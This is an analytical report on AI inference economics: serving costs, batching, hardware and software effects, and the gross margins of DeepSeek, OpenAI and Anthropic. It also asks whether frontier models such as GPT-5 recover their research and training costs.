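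Erdil compared a fuller version of this theory, covering several linked chips, with 2024 prices for Meta's Llama 3. Companies that sold access to the model seemed to charge less than twice what the chips cost to rent, which would put their gross margins below 50% even with chip rental as the only cost. Because these companies all sold the same model, they are the closest thing in AI to sellers of a commodity.

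Large batches also make each user wait longer. SemiAnalysis's *InferenceX Articles* (2026) reports that in one configuration, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's output from 5,900 tokens a second to 200. For a chip that costs $3 an hour, that would raise the cost per million tokens from $0.14 to $4.17. Some providers sell "fast modes" at premium prices, and SemiAnalysis thinks these may earn higher gross margins than ordinary service. A serving cost is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how fast each user gets answers.

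### Sparse models, precision and caching

Most leading open-weight models are now sparse, which means they use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, most of them in blocks called experts. For each token, it uses 8 of the 256 experts in each layer, or about 37 billion parameters in total, which cuts the arithmetic by a factor of 18. But the provider still needs enough memory for all 671 billion. Different users also need different experts, so fewer users share each read of an expert's parameters from memory. Yuan and Long estimate that keeping an H100's arithmetic units busy takes about 148 simultaneous users with a non-sparse model and 4,700 with R1.

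The solution is to spread the experts over many chips and pool thousands of users. Yuan and Long calculate that R1 costs $21 per million output tokens on one eight-chip server with 16 users, and $0.26 on a cluster of 96 chips. They are arguing for a rival chip designed for small installations, so a high cost for the single server helps their case. With a hundred users, the server's cost falls to $9.41, still 36 times the cluster's, but they dismiss this setup because each user would receive only 6 tokens a second.

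Economies of scale in serving do little to protect one big provider from another, though they could in principle keep small rivals out. They mostly discourage businesses from running large open-weight models for their own use. Yuan and Long put the cost of a suitable cluster at $4 million to $13 million, which is little for a company that spends $1 billion on training. The bigger obstacle is finding enough customers to keep the cluster busy.

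Providers can also store each parameter with fewer bits, which leaves less data to fetch. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, found that going from 16 bits to 8 raised the peak output of H100s by 31% for an ordinary model and by 69 to 74% for two sparse ones. On the older A100, which lacks circuits for this 8-bit format, the ordinary model's output fell. Using fewer bits can also make a model's answers worse, which limits how far providers can go.

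Caching lets a provider reuse stored results for the parts of a prompt it has already processed. This saves work in long conversations, where each new message is sent with everything that came before it. Coding agents benefit most because they work through a task in many steps. In the recorded agent sessions that SemiAnalysis uses for testing, the median input is 140,000 tokens, and a perfect cache could cover 99.2% of it, leaving about 1,100 tokens to process from scratch.

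### Capacity kept for peaks

A provider needs enough chips for its busiest hour and pays for them all day. Patil measured the cost of low demand by sending requests at different rates to Mixtral 8x7B, an older open-weight model, on two H100s that together cost $13.96 an hour. A million output tokens cost $15.25 at one request a second and $0.87 at 25 requests a second. Across all the models Patil tested, the cost at one request a second was 17 to 36 times the cost at full load.

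Patil argues that most public cost calculators either assume the hardware is fully used or ask the user to guess how busy it is. A large provider with customers in many time zones should keep its chips much busier than a company running a single server, but it will still have some quiet hours, which it can fill with discounted work or research.

### One day at DeepSeek

In March 2025 DeepSeek published figures for the system that served its V3 and R1 models. Baptista reports for Reuters, in *China’s DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day*, that this was the first time the company had revealed anything about its margins on serving models. The figures, in DeepSeek's technical post *Day 6*, cover the 24 hours to noon on 28 February, Beijing time.

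| Item | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Servers in use, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips | 226.75 on average, 278 at the peak |
| Assumed rental price | $2 per chip per hour |
| Input tokens | 608 billion, including 342 billion from the cache |
| Output tokens | 168 billion |
| Cost | $87,072 |
| Theoretical revenue | $562,027 |
| "Cost profit margin" | 545% |

The cost is the average number of chips multiplied by 24 hours and $2 per chip-hour. The revenue is what DeepSeek would have earned if it had sold every token at R1's prices: $0.14 per million input tokens from the cache, $0.55 for other input and $2.19 for output. The 545% is profit divided by cost. Dividing the same profit of $474,955 by revenue gives a gross margin of 84.5%, higher than a typical SaaS company's.

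DeepSeek said that its actual revenue was "substantially lower", for three reasons:

- V3 was much cheaper to use than R1.
- Only some services earned money, since the website and app were free.
- Customers got automatic discounts at night.

The company didn't say how much lower its actual revenue was. If it collected half of the theoretical revenue, its gross margin on computing was 69%, and if it collected a quarter, 38%. It needed to collect 15.5% of the theoretical revenue to break even. The costs already include serving free users, so the uncertainty is mostly about revenue and the assumed rent.

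DeepSeek also counted only the cost of servers that were running the model for users, because it moved idle ones to research and training at night. Paying for all 278 servers around the clock would have raised the cost to $106,752 and lowered the theoretical margin to 81%. A company without research or training to run at night would have had to pay the higher amount.

These figures support the simple formula. Each server produced about 14,800 tokens a second while generating, or 1,850 per chip, close to the 2,000 in the example. The full cost, including the other chips that were reading prompts, was $0.52 per million output tokens.

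### The same model on newer chips

SemiAnalysis has since calculated the cost of running R1 on Nvidia's GB200, which links 72 chips in one rack. The figures below combine input and output tokens, for requests with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. They assume a very large cloud company owns the hardware, and they use July 2026 costs of $1.17 an hour for an H100 and $1.86 for a GB200.

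| Tokens per second for each user | H100, cost per million tokens | GB200, cost per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 54 | $0.59 | $0.082 |
| 77 | $1.45 | $0.091 |
| 100 | $2.18 | $0.11 |

The GB200 costs about 60% more per hour than the H100 but makes tokens 7 to 20 times cheaper, largely because its linked rack can handle much bigger batches. At R1's early-2025 prices and without caching, this mix of tokens would sell for $0.73 per million. At the slowest speed, the gross margin would be 19% on the H100 and 89% on the GB200. At the two higher speeds, the H100 would lose money. A provider's margin can therefore depend as much on the age of its chips as on the quality of its model.

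*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) estimates that Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, costs $3.57 per chip-hour to own. Running R1, it produced output tokens at about two-thirds of the GB200's cost at speeds up to 100 tokens a second, and at about a third of the cost at 200. CoreWeave ran the Rubin tests on a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis hadn't verified them.

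Ibarra and colleagues also show that Rubin's cost advantage over the GB200 depends heavily on which software the GB200 runs. At 150 tokens a second, Rubin was nearly eight times cheaper than a GB200 running 2025 software, but only between 1.5 and three times cheaper than one running July 2026 software. If the two sets of tests are comparable, better software alone had made the GB200 roughly three to five times cheaper to run at that speed in about a year.

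### How fast costs are falling

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Price of Progress* that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model of a given ability by a factor of about three each year. They calculated what it cost to run models through standard tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. To separate efficiency from competition, they looked only at open-weight models, whose sellers can't charge much more than the cost of computing, and then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The method still relies on prices, so if sellers of open-weight models accepted thinner margins over the period, part of the threefold gain came from those margins rather than from efficiency.

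*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher figure. It combined the results of 38 tests into one scale of ability and found that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability fell about sixfold a year. This affects the cost of serving only indirectly, for example when developers find out how to make a small model perform as well as a large one. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a plausible range from no improvement to a 50-fold gain each year. The central estimate depends on how much three families of Llama models improved with extra computing.

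### Why each request can still cost more

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on their tests grew by a factor of three to 18 each year, even as the cost of any given level of performance fell. The best models had become larger, and they wrote much more before answering. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 at a high setting on a set of visual puzzles.

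The health-software company Winning Health measured this effect directly in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025). It ran 2,993 medical requests through nine models on two Nvidia A800 chips. It estimated that each chip cost $0.79 an hour, including electricity, maintenance and depreciation over three years, and multiplied this by the time each model took to finish. It also varied the number of simultaneous requests to find the cheapest setting that still began responding quickly and gave each user about 20 tokens a second.

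The company's own WiNGPT-3.5 took 2,034 seconds with eight requests at a time and 774 seconds with 48, so the cost fell from $0.89 to $0.34. WiNGPT-3.0, an earlier model that reasons at length, cost $3.47, about ten times the $0.34 figure, and scored lower, at 69.6 compared with 76.2 for WiNGPT-3.5.

Only part of that tenfold difference came from longer answers. WiNGPT-3.0 wrote 4.3 times as many tokens, and each token cost 2.4 times as much because the chips could handle only 16 of its requests at once without becoming too slow. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) uses a measure that would capture both effects, the cost per correct answer:

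Cost per correct answer = cost per output token × tokens per answer ÷ share of answers that are correct

Zhuang and colleagues assumed that their chips were never idle and left out the cost of host servers, networking and staff. By their formula, depreciation per productive hour would be higher if the chips were in use only 70% of the time. Renting comparable chips from Amazon at the $5.08 an hour they quote would have raised the cost of the WiNGPT-3.5 test from $0.34 to about $2.19. Their comparison between models is more reliable than their dollar figures.

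Agents multiply the number of tokens again because they keep searching, running programs and checking results before they finish. Artificial Analysis, which tests models and hardware, describes coding agents that run for hundreds of turns and routinely carry more than 100,000 tokens of earlier text. DeepSeek's system drew on an average of about 5,000 tokens of earlier text for each output token. Longer histories take up more memory, so fewer users fit in a batch. By August 2026, according to Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), long, many-step jobs like these accounted for most of the work models did for customers.

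Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA* reports Nvidia's claim, based on data from the model marketplace OpenRouter, that an agent can use about 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. Nvidia sells the chips used to generate these tokens, but the figure is reasonable for an illustration. Suppose a chat answer takes 500 output tokens at $0.42 per million, or about $0.0002. A year later, the cost per token has fallen to a third of that rate, but the user now runs an agent that uses 7,500 tokens. The request now costs about $0.001, five times as much.

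Customers who pay per token pay for the extra tokens too, so the provider's gross margin can stay the same. On flat monthly plans, the provider has to absorb the cost, limit use or raise the price.

### What the calculations leave out

All the detailed calculations above use open-weight models, because anyone can run them and measure the results. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the size of their main models, how many users share a chip or how much of their capacity is idle. If one of their models were ten times as large as R1, it could cost several times as much to serve, and outsiders would have no reliable way to tell.

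The formula also covers only the computing that produces tokens, not other costs of revenue such as customer support and payment fees. The hardware figures can be incomplete too. Some systems use separate groups of chips for reading and generating. In its comparison of two chips running the GLM 5.3 model, SemiAnalysis warns that its figures for such systems divide the cost by one group of chips instead of the total.

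These omissions can explain much of why companies report modest margins even though tokens are very cheap to produce. The provider in the first example uses 40% of its capacity, charges $5 per million tokens and has a margin of 79% on computing. If free users consume as much as paying ones, the computing cost per million paid tokens doubles to $2.08, and the margin falls to 58%. Support and payment fees of 5% of revenue lower it to 53%. If the provider also owes a cloud partner a fifth of its revenue, it reports a gross margin of 33%.

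## What private companies' reported margins show

OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, according to The Information, a technology news site. OpenAI had forecast 46%. Anthropic expected about 40% for 2025, ten percentage points below its earlier goal. Its gross margin in 2024 was −94%, meaning it spent $1.94 to deliver each dollar of revenue.

OpenAI's reported compute margin was much higher. *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says* (Bergen, 2025) cites another report from The Information, which put it at 70% in October 2025, up from 52% at the end of 2024 and about 35% in January 2024. The 70% figure is close to the SaaS benchmark of about 76%, while the other figure is less than half that benchmark.

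### From 70% to 33%

The two figures are compatible because only the gross margin includes the cost of serving free users. The table starts with OpenAI's 2025 revenue and subtracts one cost at a time. The revenue and the cost of serving paying users come from Sevilla and colleagues, who collected them from press reports. Sacra's *OpenAI* puts the total serving cost at $8.4 billion, which leaves $3.9 billion as the cost of serving free users.

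| Cost taken off | Amount | Revenue left | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | $13.1 billion | 100% |
| Serving paying users | $4.5 billion | $8.6 billion | 66% |
| Serving free users | $3.9 billion | $4.7 billion | 36% |
| Other costs of revenue | $0.4 billion | $4.3 billion | 33% |

The last row is the amount needed to reach the reported 33%. It could be customer support and payment fees, or an error in the other estimates.

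The second row gives 66% instead of 70% because it covers the whole year, during which the compute margin was still rising. If the margin rose steadily from 52% while monthly revenue roughly tripled, the 2025 average would be about 65%. Free users therefore account for about 30 of the 37 points between the two figures, timing for about four and other costs for about three.

Sevilla and colleagues calculated their total serving cost of $8.8 billion from the 33% margin, so it can't be used to check that margin. The $8.4 billion figure is a better check, though it may come from the same internal documents.

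### The audited accounts point the other way

The audited accounts that Where's Your Ed At published give a third set of margins. Cost of revenue was $2.65 billion on revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024, and $7.5 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025. The gross margin therefore rose from 28% to 43%, while the margin reported in the press fell by seven points.

Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, about 20%, could explain the difference between OpenAI's audited gross margin and its compute margin. If OpenAI counts that share as a cost of revenue and records the cost of computing for free users elsewhere, its gross margin should be about 20 points below its compute margin.

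| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gross margin in the press | 40% | 33% |
| Compute margin, estimated average for the year | 45% | 66% |
| Compute margin minus Microsoft's 20% | 25% | 46% |
| Gross margin from the audited accounts | 28% | 43% |

The last two rows are within three points of each other in both years. Marketing costs are also consistent with including computing for free users. They rose from $1.11 billion in 2024 to $5.73 billion in 2025, far more than ordinary advertising and sales staff would explain. Sevilla and colleagues assume that marketing costs other than free users' computing were $300 million in 2024 and grew in line with revenue, which gives about $1 billion for 2025. Adding $3.9 billion for free users brings the total to about $4.9 billion, most of the $5.73 billion.

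OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are harder to reconcile with the close match in the table. OpenAI recorded $6.05 billion of them as cost of revenue. Subtracting Microsoft's revenue share of about $2.6 billion leaves $3.4 billion, or three-quarters of the cost of serving paying users. If OpenAI had served free users through the same mix of suppliers, it would have paid Microsoft about $3 billion under marketing, but it paid $527 million. Either OpenAI served free users mostly on other companies' chips, or the match is partly luck.

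The reported fall from 40% to 33% is also doubtful. The 40% comes from $4 billion of revenue and $2.4 billion of serving and hosting costs. The compute margin was at most 52% in the 2024 figures, so paying users must have cost at least $1.9 billion. That leaves at most $0.5 billion for free users, compared with $3.9 billion a year later. ChatGPT's weekly users only slightly more than doubled between February 2025 and February 2026, according to *An Eye on OpenAI*, a PitchBook analyst note (Rolfes, 2026). Either the cost per free user more than tripled, or the 40% figure excluded some of the computing for free users, in which case part of the fall is only a change of definition.

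### Free use as a service or as marketing

ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, and about 50 million of them pay, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Free use costs $3.9 billion a year, which is between $4 and $5 for each free user, or $78 for each paying user, compared with the $240 a year that a subscriber on the $20-a-month plan pays.

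The argument for counting the cost of serving free users as marketing is that OpenAI could stop serving them tomorrow and still deliver everything its customers have paid for. It keeps the free version because people try it before they subscribe. Rolfes estimates that 41% of subscribers leave each year, so OpenAI needs about 20 million new ones a year to stay at 50 million. However, OpenAI's marketing budget is high for a large software company. The $5.73 billion was 44% of its 2025 revenue, while Sevilla and colleagues put the share at around 27 to 35% for Adobe, Intuit, Salesforce and ServiceNow, adding that younger firms may spend more.

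The argument against is that most free users never subscribe, yet OpenAI keeps paying to serve them. This argument became stronger when OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, because the computing that answers a free user's question now helps earn the revenue from the ad beside it. ChatGPT with ads is similar to a television station, which counts its programmes as a cost of revenue even though viewers pay nothing.

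Whether to count the cost of serving free users depends on what the margin is for. Someone who wants to know whether customers pay more for models than the models cost to run should leave free users out, and on that measure OpenAI's margin was not far below a software company's in late 2025. Someone valuing OpenAI's shares has to subtract the cost of free users, but the final profit is the same whether that cost is recorded under cost of revenue or marketing.

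The same distinction probably explains why, in Bergen's account, OpenAI had a better compute margin than Anthropic on paid accounts, but Anthropic used its total server spending more efficiently. One would expect this if Anthropic had fewer free users to support.

### Why both companies missed their forecasts

OpenAI missed its 2025 gross margin target because delivery cost more than planned. Its revenue beat its own target, as Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. But OpenAI spent 67 cents on delivery for each dollar of revenue instead of the planned 54, an overrun of 24%, or about $1.7 billion over the year. Anthropic's goal implied spending 50 cents per dollar of revenue, and it expected to spend 60, an overrun of 20%.

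The Information attributes the pressure on OpenAI's margin to cloud server costs that grew faster than revenue. Strong sales can cause this if a provider underestimates demand and has to rent more chips at short notice. If a provider plans for $100 of revenue and $54 of serving costs, its expected margin is 46%. If sales and usage are both 20% higher than planned, the extra computing would cost $10.80 at the planned price, and the margin would stay at 46%. But if the extra computing costs twice as much, the total bill is $75.60 on $120 of revenue, and the margin falls to 37%. A doubled price is plausible because some sellers charge twice as much as others for the same H100 chip.

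Unplanned purchases like these could therefore explain most of a margin miss as large as OpenAI's, and they are consistent with its revenue beating the target. But heavier use by each customer or a jump in free use would have the same effect on the margin, and the reported totals don't show how much each contributed.

Rolfes thinks the cause is structural. He argues that OpenAI built its systems around Nvidia chips in Microsoft's data centres because that was the fastest way to grow in 2022, but that this has become expensive. He estimates that Anthropic, which uses chips from several suppliers, can serve models at a third to a quarter of OpenAI's cost. That is hard to believe for 2025, when OpenAI spent about 34 cents per dollar of revenue on serving its paying users. A company with a third of OpenAI's serving costs and similar prices would have spent about 11 cents, but Anthropic expected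 to spend 60. Anthropic also missed its margin goal by ten percentage points while using several suppliers, so dependence on one supplier can't be the whole explanation.

### OpenAI's 2026 results

OpenAI's revenue and losses grew quickly in 2026. The first-quarter figures below come from Rolfes, and the rest come from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

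| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating loss | Adjusted operating margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | $5.7 billion | $6.9 billion | −122% |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion | −150% |
| Third | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion | −109% |

"Adjusted" means OpenAI left out the shares it gives employees as pay. These were worth $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), the Chinese financial site 金融界's summary of reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. Including them raises the loss to $13.5 billion and lowers the margin to −135%. Anthropic lost $567 million on about $17 billion of revenue in the same quarter.

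Adjusted costs grew by more than revenue in the third quarter, $4.1 billion against $3.3 billion, so each extra dollar of revenue came with $1.24 of extra cost. The margin still improved because the second-quarter average was higher, at $2.51 of cost per dollar of revenue.

These losses include research and training costs, so we can't work out the gross margin from them, and there seems to be no reliable gross margin for 2026. Rolfes's breakdown of the first quarter uses a gross margin of 33%, but that is the 2025 figure applied to new revenue. He also assumes that research spending was 20% of revenue, although it was 147% in the 2025 accounts, and he needs a leftover category of $6.7 billion to reach the reported loss.

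Rolfes also estimates that OpenAI spends $78 to $89 a month to serve each paying user, but this figure includes research and all the company's other spending. OpenAI spent $4.5 billion on serving paying customers in 2025. Even if it averaged only 30 million subscribers, that is $12.50 a month per subscriber, and some of the money went to serving software developers who pay by the token. A typical $20 subscription therefore probably covers the cost of its own computing, and the losses come from other spending.

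Sacra reports a projection that OpenAI's serving costs will reach $14.1 billion in 2026. OpenAI now expects $35 billion of revenue for the year, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*. These figures would give a margin of about 60%, nearly twice the 33% for 2025. But OpenAI has since raised its revenue forecast by about 16%, and its spending has exceeded forecasts by much more. The serving-cost projection may well be out of date, which would make the 60% estimate too high.

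### Advertising

Sacra reports that OpenAI's advertising business reached $1 billion in annualized revenue in August 2026. Annualized revenue, or run rate, is revenue from a short period scaled up to a year. By early December, advertising's run rate had risen from $2 billion to $3 billion, or about 6% of OpenAI's total, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

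OpenAI had projected $2.5 billion of actual advertising revenue for 2026, and it will probably fall short. Even if ads had earned the August rate of $1 billion a year (about $83 million a month) from their launch through August, and the December rate of $3 billion a year ($250 million a month) from September onwards, the total for the year would be about $1.6 billion.

Rolfes expects ads to have a margin similar to or below OpenAI's overall 33%, which makes sense if the cost of serving the free users who see them is counted against ad revenue. But OpenAI already serves those users, and showing them ads takes very little extra computing, so nearly all of the added revenue should become gross profit. An extra $3 billion in ad revenue in 2025 would have raised OpenAI's gross margin from 33% to about 45%. Advertising could therefore raise the gross margin more than its small share of revenue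 suggests, as long as free users don't start using much more computing.

### The slowdown in late 2026

OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its internal expectations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The newspaper's anonymous sources partly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI replied that its advertising was growing rapidly and that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter.

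The slowdown looks real, since OpenAI expects nearly $13 billion of revenue in the fourth quarter, or nearly $52 billion a year, which is consistent with a flat run rate. It would need to grow much faster to reach the $105 billion that 杨 gives as its forecast for 2027.

Slower growth can hurt margins because providers order computing capacity in advance. Suppose a provider pays $31 billion a year to rent enough capacity to earn $62 billion, a gross margin of 50%. If revenue is only $50 billion and the provider still owes the full rent, the margin falls to 38%. If it used the idle chips for training instead, about $6 billion of rent would move from cost of revenue to research, and the gross margin would return to 50%, although the company's overall profit or loss would be the same. A steady gross margin at OpenAI would therefore not prove that demand had kept up with its capacity.

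OpenAI has also been burning cash faster than planned. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) puts 2026 cash burn about 80% above the earlier forecast and reports that OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027. 杨 names large computing contracts and hardware development as the main causes. As in 2025, OpenAI earned more over the year than it had forecast but overspent by far more than the extra it earned. Cash burn doesn't measure gross margin, though, because it includes spending on training and on products that OpenAI doesn't sell yet.

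### Leaks and investor presentations as evidence

Companies choose the measures they show investors, and OpenAI's tend to make its finances look better. Its compute margin leaves out free users, and its adjusted loss leaves out share-based pay. The 70% compute margin came from one unnamed person and reached the press in December 2025, when OpenAI was in early talks to raise at least $10 billion from Amazon. OpenAI said that it hadn't released the figure and declined to comment further. The figure fits the later audited accounts reasonably well, but it was the most favourable of the available margins and appeared when it could help OpenAI raise money.

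Annualized revenue is a less precise measure. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, writes that OpenAI's figure combines revenue from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure.

In October 2026, this vagueness led to a dispute over a $20 billion gap in OpenAI's annualized revenue. The company's investor documents gave a figure of about $50 billion, but $70 billion had been circulating. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, describes the $70 billion as what OpenAI had told investors a month earlier. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*, attributes the gap to differences in method, and 虎嗅网 describes the $70 billion as a forecast for the end of the year. The forecast is the most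 believable explanation, because third-quarter revenue of $10 billion is equivalent to an average of $40 billion a year. At that level, an annualized rate of $50 billion by the end of September is plausible, but $70 billion is not.

Projections have changed even more. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it would spend around $600 billion on computing, and by July the figure was $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Total cash burn in the July presentation was $278 billion. In June, Rolfes had given a figure of about $665 billion through 2030. Two forecasts that far apart may not measure the same thing, and neither is a sound basis for predicting margins.

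The leaked annual accounts are better evidence, because auditors checked them and the *Financial Times* independently verified the documents. They still need careful reading, because much of OpenAI's $38.5 billion net loss in 2025 came from a change in the value of investors' rights when the company restructured. Its operating loss was $20.9 billion.

Rounding alone can change the 2024 margin by several percentage points. Press reports put revenue at $4 billion and serving and hosting costs at $2.4 billion, a margin of 40%. Audited revenue was $3.7 billion, which lowers the margin to 35% with the same costs. Using the audited cost of revenue as well, $2.65 billion, lowers it to 28%. When costs take up most of revenue, an error of a few hundred million dollars can change the gross margin by more than the margin changes from one year to the next.

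## Whether a model earns back what it cost to develop

OpenAI's gross margin for 2025 was 33% or 43%, depending on the source, and neither figure includes the cost of developing its models. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic argue that this cost is easier to bear than their annual losses suggest. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's Amodei as saying, "Every model is profitable, but the company is unprofitable every year." On this view, revenue from the current model covers the cost of developing it, and the company loses money only because it is already paying for the next, much larger one.

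### Amodei's arithmetic

Amodei gave an example on John Collison's podcast Cheeky Pint in August 2025 in which each model costs ten times as much to train as the one before. Each model goes on sale a year after training and brings in twice its training cost.

The table uses his numbers for 2023 to 2025. The 2026 row is an addition that assumes training costs stop growing. The last column, also added, assumes the company keeps 40% of revenue after serving costs, which is the gross margin Anthropic expected for 2025.

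| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result, ignoring serving costs | Profit on last year's model, ignoring serving costs | Profit on last year's model at a 40% gross margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | – | $100 million | −$100 million | – | – |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million | +$100 million | −$20 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion | +$1 billion | −$200 million |
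| 2026 | $20 billion | $10 billion | +$10 billion | +$10 billion | −$2 billion |

Amodei called the example cartoonish and declined to say how long real models take to repay their cost. The example also leaves out serving costs, which matter because a model that brings in twice its development cost needs a gross margin of at least 50% to repay it. At a 40% margin, every model in the table loses money, even after training costs level off.

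On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Amodei gave a version of the example that includes the cost of serving the model. In it, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to serve, and brings in $4 billion, for a profit of $2 billion. Meanwhile the company spends $10 billion on the next model and loses $7 billion. The example assumes a gross margin of 75%, but the model would still make a profit of $600 million at 40%, because its revenue is four times its training cost instead of twice.

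Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, makes a weaker claim, which sets aside the cost of training without saying that models repay it. Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025) quotes him as saying that OpenAI was profitable on inference and "If we didn't pay for training, we'd be a very profitable company." OpenAI's revenue did exceed its serving costs, so the claim about inference is true. The claim about the whole company doesn't fit the audited accounts for 2025, which Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* sets out in full. OpenAI had $13.07 billion in revenue and spent $14.8 billion on delivery, marketing and administration, so it would have lost $1.7 billion even if it had done no research.

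### GPT-5's four months

Sevilla and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-5. They had no sales figures for individual models, so they counted all of OpenAI's sales while GPT-5 was its main model, from 7 August to 11 December 2025.

| Item | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue | $6.1 billion |
| Serving and related computing | $4.3 billion |
| **Gross profit** | **$1.8 billion (30%)** |
| Staff outside research | $1.2 billion |
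| Sales and marketing, without free users' computing | $0.5 billion |
| Administration | $0.2 billion |
| **Operating result before research** | **about zero** |
| Research in the four months before launch | $5.3 billion |

OpenAI's monthly revenue rose from just over $1 billion in July to about $1.7 billion at the end of the year, and Sevilla and colleagues assumed steady growth in between. They also assumed that the four months they studied accounted for the same share of the year's serving costs as of its revenue. When they varied their assumptions, the gross margin ranged from 25% to 45% and the operating margin before research from −30% to 10%. They left out Microsoft's share of revenue, which would have added $1.2 billion to OpenAI's costs.

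OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research in the four months before the launch and earned about $2 billion of gross profit in the four months after it. Even a 45% gross margin would have raised that profit to only $2.7 billion. To recover the research spending in that time, OpenAI would have needed a gross margin of 87%, higher than a typical software company's.

The audited accounts, which came out later, would raise the shortfall from $3.5 billion to $4.1 billion. They show research and development spending of $19.18 billion for 2025, compared with Sevilla and colleagues' estimate of $15 billion. If the same share of it was spent in the four months before GPT-5, the research cost $6.7 billion. The audited gross margin of 43% would give a gross profit of $2.6 billion.

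### From 48% to 30%

The first version of the study, published in January 2026, gave a gross margin of 48%, which implies serving costs of about $3.2 billion. Sevilla and colleagues raised their estimate of these costs in March, after press reports put OpenAI's full-year gross margin at 33%.

The revision also moved the cost of computing for free users from marketing to serving costs. The Information had reported $2 billion of sales and marketing spending for the first half of 2025, compared with $300 million for all of 2024, and Sevilla and colleagues concluded that the larger figure included this computing.

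An extra $1.1 billion in serving costs lowered the margin from 48% to 30%, and the original estimate now lies outside the study's own range. The revised figure is close to OpenAI's 33% margin for the year because Sevilla and colleagues calculated it from that number, rather than measuring GPT-5 separately. The comparison with research spending is much less sensitive to serving costs. Even at a 48% margin, OpenAI would have earned $2.9 billion, little more than half of what it spent on research before the launch.

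### Which research belongs to GPT-5

The $5.3 billion covers all of OpenAI's research between the release of its previous reasoning model, o3, in April 2025 and the launch of GPT-5 in August. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that there is no precise way to assign research to one model. GPT-5's true cost could be higher, because work on earlier models such as o1 probably helped it, or lower, because some of the research in those four months will help later models.

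Splitting research costs between models does little to close the gap unless a model uses much less earlier research than it contributes to later models. GPT-5 would break even if OpenAI could charge two-thirds of the $5.3 billion to later models, but the same rule would charge GPT-5 for two-thirds of the research done before it. Sevilla and colleagues assume that research spending grows 2.3-fold a year, so the previous four months of research would have cost about $4 billion. GPT-5's share would then be roughly $4.5 billion, not much less than the original $5.3 billion.

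Selling models for longer brings in more gross profit, but it also requires more spending on research. OpenAI replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 in December, and Sevilla and colleagues extended their calculation to include the new model's first three months. This added about $2 billion in gross profit and at least $2 billion in research costs. The totals were then about $4 billion in gross profit and more than $7 billion in research costs. Sevilla and colleagues thought another three months of sales might bring the models to break-even.

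If OpenAI had stopped all research in August and kept its customers, it would have earned back the $5.3 billion in about nine months. But its customers would probably not have stayed that long, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. A provider can charge extra for quality only while its lead lasts. Sevilla and colleagues compare leading models to infrastructure that loses its value very quickly.

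### The final training run and the rest of the bill

Whether a model is profitable also depends on what counts as its development cost. Before the final training run, which produces the model that customers use, developers use a great deal of computing to run experiments, generate artificial training data and train models they never release.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of three companies' research computing went into final training runs. They compared each company's spending over a year with the estimated cost of training the models it released, allowing a three-month delay between spending and release.

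| Company | Research computing in a year | Share spent on final training runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The figure for MiniMax, another Chinese developer, depends heavily on a very uncertain estimate for one video model. Without that model's family, the share falls to about 12%.

If GPT-5's final run also took a tenth of the research computing in the four months before its launch, the run cost about $0.3 billion, and OpenAI earned that back in three weeks. Amodei's claim is therefore easily true if a model's cost means only its final run, but false for GPT-5 if the cost includes the research that made the run possible. In his examples, he gives a cost to "train" each model without saying which he means. The wider definition is better for judging a business, because a company can't choose the right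 final run without doing the experiments first.

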